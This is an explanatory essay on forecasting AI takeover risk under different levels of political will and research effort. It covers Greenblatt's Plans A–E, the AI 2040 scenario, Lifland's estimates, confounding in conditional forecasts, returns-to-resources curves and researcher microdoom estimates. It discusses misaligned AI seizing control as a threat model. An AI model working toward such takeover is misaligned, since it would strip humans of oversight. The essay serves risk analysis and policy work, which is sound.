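Splitting the risk into factors shows where extra resources might have an effect, but someone still has to guess how much each factor would change and how that would affect the others. A more direct approach is to ask for a separate probability at each of several levels of effort. Few people have published a full set of answers, and those who have mostly define effort by political will, because it determines how much time and computing power safety researchers get.

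### Five levels of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranked five situations by how much governments and companies are willing to do about misaligned AI.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About ten years, heavy investment, and a slow, controlled takeoff |
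| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time for focused work |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited share of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

The aims change with the time available. Under Plan C the company has only months, so it tries to get AI systems to the point where they can take over making their successors safe, even if the arrangement is "janky". The team in Plan D has less say, so it gets what safety research it can out of the systems it has and prepares for a handover that is at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E hardly anyone would put a safety method into practice, so Greenblatt thinks the useful work is building political will.

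He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so in his view most of the danger depends on how people respond. Someone who thought alignment was either trivial or impossible would give nearly the same figure for every plan.

Even so, Greenblatt weighs how likely each plan is against the risk that remains under it, and concludes that most effort should go into improving outcomes under Plans C and D rather than working towards Plan A. The staff and leaders of AI companies are therefore unusually important, because under Plans C and D no government will do the work for them.

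### Plan A and its alternatives

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for the top of this scale. Its six authors, who include Greenblatt, present their Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In the story, the United States proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. Each country declares its AI chips and lets the other inspect its data centres. All new training stops while the two countries install devices that can detect it. Development resumes in 2030 with nearly all research open to view, and stops again in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field. Huge numbers of these expert-level systems then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. Superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond any human expert, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

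*AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario and its supplements. If Plan A does happen, *AI 2040* gives a 70–81% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, so the plan it recommends leaves a takeover risk of 19–30%.

That is far above the 7% Greenblatt gave for his own Plan A nine months earlier. He may have become more pessimistic, but the two conditions also differ. His original Plan A assumes enough political will for about ten years of cooperation. The 2026 figures cover a plan that governments attempt, and they may carry it out badly or abandon it halfway. Two estimates for "Plan A" can therefore differ by 12 points or more even if the forecasters agree about AI.

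A longer pause isn't always safer, either. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives several reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The main one is that agreements break down. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The project estimates that about 1.5% of existing chips would escape tracking, and that a country hiding them would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a laboratory small enough to hide could train something dangerous. And each year without advanced AI is another year of exposure to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If he is right, the chance of success rises with the length of the pause for a while and then falls. Alexander thinks the limit is a matter of decades.

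### What a shift between plans is worth

Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compared Plan A with its alternatives in a supplement. The table gives his median estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, for plans begun in early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. The last column gives the range of odds across five of the authors.

| Plan | What happens | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover | Odds that it happens |
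|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown, with open research | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the longer lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation buys at least two months | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company gives up at least a month of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

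Lifland says he is very much not confident in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C or D. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely.

These figures are enough for a rough baseline. The midpoints of the odds are 9%, 11.5%, 16.5%, 15% and 37.5%, which add up to 89.5%. The rest covers other outcomes, such as an indefinite halt. Scaling the five midpoints up to 100% and averaging gives

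(9 × 72 + 11.5 × 50 + 16.5 × 45 + 15 × 40 + 37.5 × 25) / 89.5 ≈ 39%

so the chance of a takeover is about 61%. No single author holds this view, since it combines one person's conditional estimates with the middle of a group's odds. The most hopeful odds in the table would raise the average to 44%, and the least hopeful would lower it to 33%.

Now suppose a campaign moves ten points of probability from one plan to another. The gain is a tenth of the difference between their chances of avoiding takeover:

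- from D to C, 1.5 percentage points
- from C to C+, 0.5
- from C+ to B, 0.5
- from B to A, 2.2
- from D straight to A, 4.7

Ten points would be a lot for any campaign to achieve, because Plan A starts at about 9% and its probability would have to more than double. A campaign that raised Plan A's probability by one point, all of it taken from Plan D, would add slightly under half a point to the chance of avoiding takeover.

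The same numbers help explain why Greenblatt concentrates on C and D. Plan D accounts for 52% of the total takeover risk in the table (each plan's probability times the risk under it), C and C+ for another 33%, and Plan A for less than 5%. Improving a plan matters more when that plan is more likely. Raising the chance of avoiding takeover by ten percentage points within Plan D adds 4.2 points to the overall chance, while the same improvement within Plan A adds 1.0.

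So a ten-point improvement within Plan D is worth nearly as much as moving ten points of probability from D to A. The table doesn't show which is easier to achieve. Lifland expects only 200 researcher-years of safety work in total under Plan D, compared with a million under Plan A. That is so little that a few dozen more good people could make a real difference, though it may also be too little for anything they do to matter much.

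Moving up one step can also make the next step easier, which a simple average doesn't include. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later. The argument is that American restraint would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have fewer strong American models to learn from. If so, moving probability from D to C+ also raises the chance of reaching A later, and is worth more than the two points the table implies.

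After working on the same document for about a year, the authors still disagree more about how dangerous each plan is than about which one will happen. For Plan D, their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 10% (Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project) to 55% (Greenblatt). Replacing Lifland's 25% with each of these figures in turn gives averages of 33% and 52%. For the scenario's version of Plan C, Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at about 20%, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author, put it at roughly 70%. Lifland says about 50%, although his table implies 60%, perhaps because the two versions of the plan differ slightly.

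The size of the gain also depends on the outcome chosen. Lifland gives Plan A a 42% chance of leading to a great future and Plan D a 10% chance, so moving from D to A adds 32 points by this measure instead of 47.

### Three views on how much effort matters

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field working on misaligned AI hardly grows and makes no very surprising discovery. He therefore prefers the word "playbook" to "plan". Starting a company takes a plan because no company will exist by default, but he thinks humanity might come through advanced AI by default, and that each useful measure improves the odds. His measures are alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects that succeed commercially,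 and information security.

Someone can believe humanity has a nontrivial chance of muddling through and still think effort is very valuable. Lifland, for example, gives a 25% chance under Plan D but would still much prefer Plan A. Karnofsky rejects the idea that everything short of a complete solution is wasted.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, comes close to that view. MIRI spent two decades on alignment research, then began campaigning for an international halt because its leaders concluded that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They think Plans B, C and D all end in much the same way, so they expect moving probability from D to C or doubling the research budget to gain almost nothing unless somebody also stops the race.

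*AI 2040* includes a plan of this kind, Plan S, under which governments stop frontier development indefinitely. It says Plan S might even be better than Plan A, partly because well-meaning regulators would be less likely to botch a simple ban. Hamamoto sets out two reasons why it still favors Plan A: a halt would probably collapse into another race within a decade or so, and researchers would probably learn less about alignment while AI stood still, so the new race would begin with less safety work done. Somebody who expects a treaty to last and thinks alignment needs generations of work should probably side with MIRI.

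Sceptics think the risk is too small for effort to change much. The median sceptic in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12%. A programme that removed that risk entirely would raise the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe by 0.12 percentage points, about a twelfth of the gain that Lifland's numbers imply for a ten-point shift from D to C. This argument doesn't depend on whether safety research works, but it only covers the study's narrow definition of catastrophe. The same sceptics thought a broader set of very bad outcomes far more likely, and effort could matter much more for those.

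A single baseline can hide these differences. Two people could both give humanity a one-in-four chance on the expected course, one holding Karnofsky's view and the other MIRI's, and they would spend the next million dollars on entirely different things.

### A level of effort is also evidence about the world

A world in which people make a great effort tends to differ from other worlds in many other ways. Its governments may be more competent, its leading company may be further ahead, or the danger may be easier to see. These differences affect the outcome independently of the effort, so the gap in probability between two plans is usually not the effect of moving from one to the other.

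In an invented case, two kinds of world are equally likely. In the competent kind, institutions work well and have an 80% chance of making a strong effort on AI safety. In the incompetent kind, that chance is 20%. A strong effort raises the chance of success by ten percentage points in both kinds of world.

| | Weak effort | Strong effort |
|---|---|---|
| Competent world | 70% | 80% |
| Incompetent world | 30% | 40% |

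Suppose a forecaster is asked for the chance of success given strong effort. She correctly reasons that strong effort means the world is probably competent (80% likely), and answers 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72%. Given weak effort, the world is probably incompetent (80% likely), so she answers 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38%. In these figures, strong effort adds 10 points to the chance of success, whether the world is competent (70% to 80%) or incompetent (30% to 40%). A donor who reads the 34-point gap between her two answers as the value of strong effort will overestimate that value more than threefold.

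The remedy is to hold the mix of worlds fixed. If w stands for the kind of world, the forecaster's answer is

P(success | r) = Σ P(success | r, w) × P(w | r)

while the donor needs

P(success | do(r)) = Σ P(success | r, w) × P(w)

Only the last term changes. With the two worlds again equally likely, the probability is 60% with strong effort and 50% with weak effort, so the difference is again the true effect of ten percentage points.

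A 2021 survey shows how hard it is to get people to answer the donor's question. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He also asked how likely the same harm was because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

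Bensinger tried to isolate the effect of extra research by asking people to imagine that computer emulations of human brains let ten thousand top researchers work for 200 subjective years before advanced AI arrived, while nothing else about the world changed. That is two million researcher-years, about twice what Lifland expects under Plan A. If research never does harm, the median answer implies that this effort would raise the probability by 20 percentage points.

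Some respondents couldn't keep everything else fixed. One pointed out that a civilisation willing to stop and do two centuries of research first must also be willing to sacrifice competitiveness, which would remove most of the risk. Another thought such a world would surely put far more into governance and ethics as well, and didn't know how to account for that. The question also didn't specify who would build the AI. A third respondent estimated the effect at 15% if the researchers handed a blueprint to the builders, who might ignore it, and at about 30% if the researchers built the system themselves.

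The answers also varied by employer. On the question about AI systems failing to do what people intended, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer gave a median of 70%, while those from OpenAI gave a median of 26%. These figures are now five years old and mainly of historical interest, but Bensinger's attempt to specify the comparison is still better than most.

Estimates for particular policies have the same problem. In spring 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. About 20 forecasters and specialists took part, though only five or six answered a typical question. They estimated the chance that programs built around language models would begin to improve themselves, which is only a step on some paths to catastrophe. The median forecast was 90%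 without any restriction on how such programs can call the underlying model, 67% with the restriction, and 60% with both the restriction and export controls on powerful models.

At first sight the restriction alone removes 23 points and the export controls add a mere 7. But the participants also gave a 7% chance that the United States would adopt the restriction by 2027, and a 5% chance that it would adopt both policies. So in five out of seven cases where the restriction exists, the export controls exist too. For the 67% to be a correct average over those cases, the figure for the restriction without export controls would have to be about 84.5%:

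(5/7) × 60 + (2/7) × 84.5 ≈ 67

On that reading, the restriction alone removes only five or six points, and most of the benefit comes from having both. With so few forecasters, the numbers may be inconsistent. Still, an official who took 23 points as the effect of the restriction alone could overestimate it by a factor of four.

The error can also run the other way. The workshop gave a 30% chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI disaster came first, and 10% otherwise. Learning that the limits exist therefore triples the odds that a disaster has already happened. If the chance was 50% beforehand, it rises to 75%. Worlds with limits could then look more dangerous than worlds without them, even if the limits help. (A "moderate" disaster needed only to draw a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security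 Council, and participants put the chance of one by 2030 at 80%.)

For plans A to E, overstating the gain from moving between plans seems the more likely error. In Lifland's table, takeoff lasts about five weeks longer under C than under D (1.1 years rather than one), yet the chance of avoiding takeover is 40% rather than 25%. Going from C to A adds nearly five years and 32 points. Perhaps the first few weeks are extraordinarily valuable, or a company that slows down also puts much more of its computing power into safety. But a company that gives up part of its lead is also likely to have careful managers who listen to its safety staff, so it would probably do better than average even if it never slowed down. If half of the 15-point gap comes from these traits, moving ten points of probability from D to C by forcing an ordinary company to wait raises the chance of avoiding takeover by about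 0.75 points, not 1.5.

*AI 2040* avoids part of this problem by assuming that America acts wisely, while China and everyone else have to behave believably, as Astral Codex Ten explains. That comes close to setting one country's policy and seeing what follows. But the assumption also makes America wise in every later decision, and a real president whom campaigners had persuaded to sign a treaty might not be. The 72% covers a range of ways of carrying out the plan, which helps, but a government that signs under pressure probably belongs near the bottom of that range.

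Forecasters could reduce the error by naming the cause of the change. When asked "What is the risk if the leading company spends three months of its lead on safety?", they may imagine an admirable company. They would have to answer differently if the question described today's leading company, with its present managers and rivals, and said that a court had ordered it to stop training for three months. The same approach would suit one of the AI Futures Project's proposals for domestic regulation, a rule that developers devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety work that outsiders can inspect. A legislature could pass that rule without anyone at the companies becoming wiser, so a forecaster could say what the same companies would do with the extra computing power.

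## Choosing a curve that links resources to risk

Asking for the probability of success at several levels of effort leaves large gaps between those levels. A foundation deciding whether to pay for ten more researchers needs an estimate inside one of those gaps, which requires a curve, a formula for how the chance of success rises with resources. Even with identical inputs, the choice of formula can change the estimated effect of one more researcher about fiftyfold, yet it is easy to make without much thought because the formula takes up only one line of a spreadsheet.

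The usual curves fit one general form:

P(success | R) = P₀ + A × F(R)

P₀ is the chance of success if safety work achieves nothing, and A is how much the work would add if it achieved everything it could. A is usually less than the remaining risk, since a developer can ignore a safety method that works. F(R) is the fraction of A, from 0 to 1, to expect from resources R. The marginal effect of resources is A multiplied by the slope of F.

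| Curve | F(R) | Slope of F | Belief that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R / R_full | 1 / R_full, the same everywhere | The work is a pile of similar tasks with a known cost |
| Threshold | 0 below D, 1 from D upwards | Zero, apart from the jump at D | There is one all-or-nothing problem of known difficulty D |
| Logarithmic | ln(R/R_min) / ln(R_max/R_min) | 1 / (R × ln(R_max/R_min)) | The effort needed could be of almost any size between R_min and R_max |
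| S-shaped | R^b / (R^b + M^b) | b × F × (1 − F) / R | The effort needed is probably somewhere near M |

Here R_full is the amount of resources that would complete the work, M is the amount at which F reaches one half, and b sets how steeply the S-shaped curve rises around M.

### Problems with a known cost

A straight line suits work that consists of many similar tasks. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives the example of paying people to haul away a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard, where twice the money removes roughly twice the rubbish. A reader objected that even this has a limit, because only so many trucks fit in the yard. Some safety work, such as inspecting data centres one after another, may be close to linear, but few people think alignment research is.

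A straight line is still useful for small changes in resources, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. Someone who knows the slope at today's level of effort can multiply it by the size of a grant to estimate the grant's effect on risk. The same calculation is unreliable for a tenfold increase.

A threshold suits a problem where work yields nothing until it is finished. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) compares building a railway with proving Fermat's last theorem. Both efforts are worth little if they stop at 99%. But the railway's builders know the cost to within a factor of two or three, while Fermat could not have known whether a proof would take six months or three centuries. Open questions in alignment look more like the theorem, because it is hard to know in advance how much work they need.

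Treating a guess about such a problem as a fact leads to large errors. Suppose the rest of the world will put 100 units of effort into a problem, a campaign could add 20, and the best guess is that the problem needs 110. If that guess is certain to be right, the campaign raises the chance of a solution from 0 to 100%. But suppose the guess could be wrong by a factor of 11 either way, and the effort needed is equally likely to fall in any doubling between 10 and 1,210. The campaign then raises the chance by only ln(120/100) / ln(1,210/10), or 3.8 percentage points.

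That may still be an excellent use of money. finm recommends "a kind of moderate fatalism", in which people work on the problem while accepting that they probably won't make the difference. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who did much of the early work on this question at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that relying on a single guess can also make work look less promising than it is. If the best guess in the example were 200 units, the campaign would seem worthless because it only reaches 120. But if the true requirement could still be up to 11 times higher or lower than the guess, the campaign adds 3.8 points.

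### Deriving the logarithmic curve

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has some difficulty D, and that people solve it completely once total resources reach D and not at all before. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest power of ten. He suggests testing for this degree of ignorance by checking that there is no amount X for which one is more than 30% confident that D lies between X and 10X.

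Beliefs that vague, drawn on a scale where each step is a doubling, form a low and wide hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat box. D is equally likely to fall in any doubling between R_min, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and R_max, the most that could plausibly be necessary. The chance of success with resources R is then the share of those doublings that R has covered:

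F(R) = ln(R/R_min) / ln(R_max/R_min)

Each doubling of resources (R) adds the same amount, ln 2 / ln(R_max/R_min). Because each doubling requires twice as many additional resources as the one before, the effect of one more unit falls as 1/R.

Suppose a safety problem needs somewhere between 100 and 10 million researcher-years. That range covers five tenfold steps. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each step, every tenfold increase in work adds 20 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem, and every doubling adds about 6. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years raises the chance from 20% to about 26%. Going from one million to two million also adds about 6 points but takes a thousand times as much extra work. One more researcher-year adds about 0.0087 percentage points at 1,000 researcher-years and about 0.0043 at 2,000.

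The 30% test also limits how much a doubling of resources can add to the chance of success. If no tenfold range may hold more than 30% of the probability, a flat box must span at least 3.3 powers of ten, so a doubling adds at most 9 percentage points. Someone who says that doubling the research budget would add 30 points to the chance of solving alignment is claiming to know quite a lot about how hard alignment is.

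If people put R into the problem without solving it, they learn that D is larger than R. Values of D below R are ruled out and the probabilities of the remaining values rise in proportion, so the chance of success from one more unit becomes 1 / (R × ln(R_max/R)). In the example, a thousand researcher-years without success raise this chance from 87 to 109 in a million. The update assumes that people would recognise a solution if they had one. That isn't obvious for alignment, because a method that works on today's systems may fail on a stronger one, and people could also reject a method that would work.

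The box artificially makes success certain at R_max. A Pareto distribution avoids this because it has a long tail and no upper limit. The Global Priorities Project credits Fallenstein and Mennen with proposing it for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. After R units without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/R, where α describes how thin the tail is. The 1/R factor appears here too, which is some reassurance that it doesn't depend on the box. Cotton-Barratt prefers the box because most people find it easier to guess the largest plausible effort than α.

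Even the guess at the largest plausible effort, R_max, can be rough. If R_max in the example is a billion researcher-years instead of 10 million, the effect of one more researcher-year falls by only 29%, because the formula contains the logarithm of the range. Cotton-Barratt (2014) concludes in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* that this part of tractability can rarely change an answer by more than about a factor of ten.

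Kwa turns the same reasoning into a rule of thumb. He treats a typical problem as one with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and he thinks most solvable problems are more tractable than that. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved after one doubling, and such problems are rare. The tractability of most problems worth considering should therefore lie within a hundredfold range. This is a useful check on claims that alignment is a thousand times harder to make progress on than some other cause, though it assumes the logarithmic curve.

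Alignment may also be many problems instead of one. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole research fields, where the benefit again grows roughly with the logarithm of resources. In a field, researchers can solve the easy problems first, so the curve can describe the progress people observe as well as their uncertainty beforehand.

Lifland's figures for Plan D (25%, with 200 researcher-years of safety work) and Plan A (72%, with a million) can illustrate such a curve for AI. Going from 200 to a million takes about 12.3 doublings, so a logarithmic curve through both points rises 3.8 percentage points per doubling. On that curve, one more researcher-year raises the probability by about 276 in a million under Plan D and about 0.06 in a million under Plan A. These gains are probably too high for research alone, since Plan A differs from Plan D in many other ways.

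### When the logarithm fails

A reader of Kwa's essay called logarithmic returns "an ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for someone who knows nothing about a problem's structure. The reader gave Covid vaccines as a counterexample. Nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the disease appeared, but everyone knew that distributing doses to billions of people had a large minimum cost. The first doublings of spending, such as from $1 million to $2 million, were therefore worth almost nothing, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might solve the problem.

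An upper limit on the resources needed can also distort the curve. Suppose a slow method would certainly work for 100,000 units, and the only uncertainty is whether a quicker one exists. The chance of success then grows roughly logarithmically for most of the range, but jumps as spending nears 100,000. For AI safety, a minimum resource requirement seems more likely than a guaranteed slow method. If a technique has to be tested on very large models before anyone can trust it, a budget too small for one such test may achieve very little.

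The problem may also be impossible, or possible only with ideas that nobody has yet. Cotton-Barratt handles impossibility by multiplying the whole curve by the probability that a solution exists. Failed attempts then lower that probability. If someone starts with even odds that a solution exists, and work covers half the doublings in the box without finding it, the probability falls to one in three. Informed people may reasonably disagree about how much of the box two decades of alignment research have covered.

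Another of Kwa's readers studied how countries might adapt to extreme heat and found no organisations working on it that could accept donations. In a very small field, donors first have to fund the creation of institutions that can use their money, so early returns may be far below what the 1/R formula gives. The formula also becomes infinite at zero resources, which is a reason to doubt it there.

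It also matters whether the problem has a deadline. Cotton-Barratt points out that extra research often brings forward a solution that somebody would have found eventually. In his 2014 example, nuclear fusion, he assumes $5 billion of spending a year, benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time people have spent a hundred times as much as they have already. Each extra dollar then yields about $22 of benefits, all from having fusion sooner. A safety method that arrives after an AI system has taken control has no benefits, so for AI the relevant R is the work done before then.

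finm identifies a less obvious problem, which is that the difficulty of a task and the value of doing it may be related. Imagine a sealed box that is equally likely to contain a nearly impossible puzzle worth $1,000 or a trivial puzzle worth $1. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about one half, so an hour's work seems to be worth $250. (finm's own figures are ten times too high, by a slip.) It is actually worth less than a dollar, because the solver will almost never win the larger prize. Something similar could hold for alignment. If it is easy, companies will probably solve it without help, and extra work has little to add. If it is extremely hard, there is much more to gain, but the extra work may achieve nothing. Multiplying an average A by an average F would then make the work look better than it is.

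Funders don't agree on the logarithm even as a default. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy tends to assume logarithmic returns for its own grants but has modelled the charity evaluator GiveWell's returns with a power law, under which the effect of the next dollar falls as R^(−0.375). An exponent of 0 gives a straight line, and −1 gives the logarithmic curve. Doubling the budget cuts the effect of the next dollar by half under the logarithm but by only 23% under the power law. GiveWell can estimate its exponent from charities with measurable results, but nobody can do that for existential risk.

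### S-shaped curves and log odds

The flat box is a simplification, because most people who are unsure how hard a problem is still think the middle of their range is likelier than the ends. Adding up a distribution that peaks in the middle gives an S-shaped curve on a scale of doublings, with progress that is slow at first, then faster, then slow again. The logarithmic curve is a straight-line approximation to the middle of that S. The Global Priorities Project judges that, in a typical case, the box is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. The error can be much larger at the ends.

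An S-shaped curve can also make each extra dollar worth more than the last, which a logarithmic curve never does. With b = 2 in the formula above, returns increase until F reaches 25% and then diminish, while with b = 1 or less they diminish from the start. So a claim that AI safety still has increasing returns needs a reason why the curve would be that steep, such as a minimum size below which teams can't work properly.

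The curve looks simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If F is itself the chance of success, the odds are (R/M)^b. Each doubling of resources then multiplies the odds by 2^b and adds a fixed amount to the log odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). Log odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about +4.6 at 99%.

In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed that people working on AI risk measure their progress in log odds. He thought by then that humanity's chance of survival was very close to zero. Doubling such a small chance still leaves it very close to zero, so the work may seem pointless. In log odds, it counts as much as doubling the odds from any other starting point. Yudkowsky counted each doubling as one bit of "dignity". He also hoped to stop people from betting everything on a convenient assumption just because they saw no hope without it. In his experience,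 people rarely stop at one such assumption and are soon planning for a world that is nothing like the real one.

The same gain in log odds can mean very different gains in probability.

| Chance of success | After doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 25% | 40.0% | 15.0 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

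For small changes, the gain in the probability of success is P × (1 − P) times the gain in natural log odds, where P is the current probability. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. A grant that adds 0.001 to the log odds of success averts 250 microdooms if the chance of success is 50%, and about 10 if it is 1%. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when the chance seemed to be around 50%, which is where effort has the largest effect on this kind of curve.

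Log odds can help people with different baselines talk about the same project. In Lifland's estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan C raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. If his co-authors agreed about the doubling, Kokotajlo, who starts from 10%, would expect a gain of 8 percentage points, and Greenblatt, who starts from 55%, would expect 16. They could agree about the plan's effect on the odds and still value it differently by a factor of two. This assumes that the project multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, which holds if the S-shaped curve is right and people disagree only about M.

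Much of the reaction to Yudkowsky's proposal was about its tone. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted the goal of increasing the log odds for the sake of argument, but called the talk of dignity demotivating and depressing. Using log odds can also lead someone to rank projects in the wrong order. This can happen if they are unsure which kind of world they live in, score each project in each possible world, and average the bits. Ranking projects by how much each raises the overall log odds avoids this error. It gives the same order as ranking them by overall probability, because log odds rise whenever probability does.

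Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.01% or 50%. One project would quadruple the odds in the 0.01% case and change nothing in the 50% case, for an average gain of one bit (a doubling of the odds). A second project would double the odds in the 50% case and change nothing in the 0.01% case, for an average gain of half a bit. The first raises the overall chance of success by 0.015 percentage points and the second by 8.3, so the second is the better choice for anyone who wants humanity to survive, even though it gains fewer bits on average.

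### What one more researcher adds

Some simple models from 2023 give estimates of the effect of one additional person working on AI safety. Their assumptions were an existential risk from AI of more than 20% and a field of 350 people. That figure for the field's size is out of date, but the models are worth reworking because people still make estimates in much the same way.

The main model was logarithmic. A field of 100,000 people, the "ideal" size, would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and the curve started from a single person. The marginal effect at 350 people is

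0.20 / (350 × ln(100,000/1)) ≈ 0.00005

or 49 microdooms, to use the rounding of the time. If the curve starts from the existing 350 people instead, the logarithm becomes ln(100,000/350) and the answer doubles to about 100.

The choice of starting point reflects a belief about how much the field has already achieved. If the curve starts from one person, the first 350 people have already removed 10.2 of the 20 points, whereas if it starts from 350, all 20 points are still available. Neither belief is absurd, but a reader who sees only the result can't tell which one produced it. The ideal size matters much less. Raising it a hundredfold, to 10 million people, lowers the answer from the one-person curve from 49 to 35.

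A linear version assumed that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 percentage points. Dividing that by the 9,650 added people gives about 10 microdooms per person.

A third version used a Pareto distribution for a different purpose, to describe how much people's impact varies. It assumed that the 350 people were already cutting the risk by 10 percentage points together, and that a tenth of them accounted for 90% of the reduction. On these assumptions, the mean person averted 286 microdooms, the median person 31, and a person at the 90th percentile 269. The mean is above the 90th percentile because the top 35 people averted an average of about 2,570 each.

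The mean of 286 microdooms per person is an average effect, calculated by dividing 10 percentage points by 350 people. Under the logarithmic curve that starts from one person, the first 350 people also reduce the risk by about 10 points, but the next person reduces it by only 49 microdooms. The two figures differ nearly sixfold only because the 49 is a marginal effect. A donor deciding whether to fund another position needs the marginal figure, adjusted for how good the new person is likely to be.

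The 2023 models differ in their inputs as well as their curves, so it is hard to isolate the curve's effect. Suppose instead that every curve adds about 20 points as the field grows from 350 people to 100,000. The S-shaped curve here has b = 2 and is halfway up at about 5,900 people, which is as many doublings from 350 as from 100,000.

| Curve | Microdooms averted by one more person at 350 | At about 3,400 people |
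|---|---|---|
| Threshold at a known size of 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | 2 | 2 |
| S-shaped | 4 | 22 |
| Logarithmic | 100 | 10 |

At 350 people, the logarithmic curve makes one more person fifty times as valuable as the straight line does. At 3,400 people, one more person is most valuable under the S-shaped curve. Someone who accepts the logarithmic curve should therefore hurry to hire the next few people, but under the S-shaped curve they should care more about whether the field will ever reach several thousand.

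The total risk limits how much any curve can show being averted. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% in the 2023 study equals 1,200 microdooms, so if 350 people removed all of that risk, they would avert an average of less than 4 microdooms each. In the 2023 models, every added professional averts at least one microdoom, but that result depends on assuming a large risk and leaving out thresholds and harmful work.

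Newer estimates do not always have better inputs. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* was drafted and sourced with help from a language model. Its author later could not say where one of its figures had come from and warned that others were probably wrong too. He now recommends that readers enter their own numbers in its calculator. That is good advice for any such calculator, but readers who change only the numbers are still relying on someone else's choice of curve.

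## Modelling time, computing power and safety knowledge together

A curve that links total effort to the chance of success leaves out when people do the work and where they get the computing power. A year of safety research helps more if it comes before companies build their most dangerous systems. Safety research also uses the same chips that companies use to build those systems and serve customers. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combined time, computing power and safety knowledge in four preprints dated November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one AI developer through the takeoff period and adds up the risk of catastrophe month by month. Catastrophe here means that people irreversibly lose control of AI systems whose goals their developers did not intend.

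### The example that supplies the numbers

Gan takes the most important numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post about how the American government could slow development of the most advanced AI. The simplest of its four options is a temporary pause. A second would reserve at least 70% of each company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. A third would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The project prefers the fourth, a cap on risk, if a government could run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each company creates, and the government would hold every company below a limit, such as 1% a month.

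In the post's hypothetical example, such assessors expect the takeoff period to last 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Under the cap, which the project calls a safety-case regime, the chance falls to about 40% and the United States stays ahead of China. The project describes itself as highly uncertain and offers these figures "for the sake of example". It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, so regulators would have roughly a year of lead to use.

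### Danger per month and danger per advance

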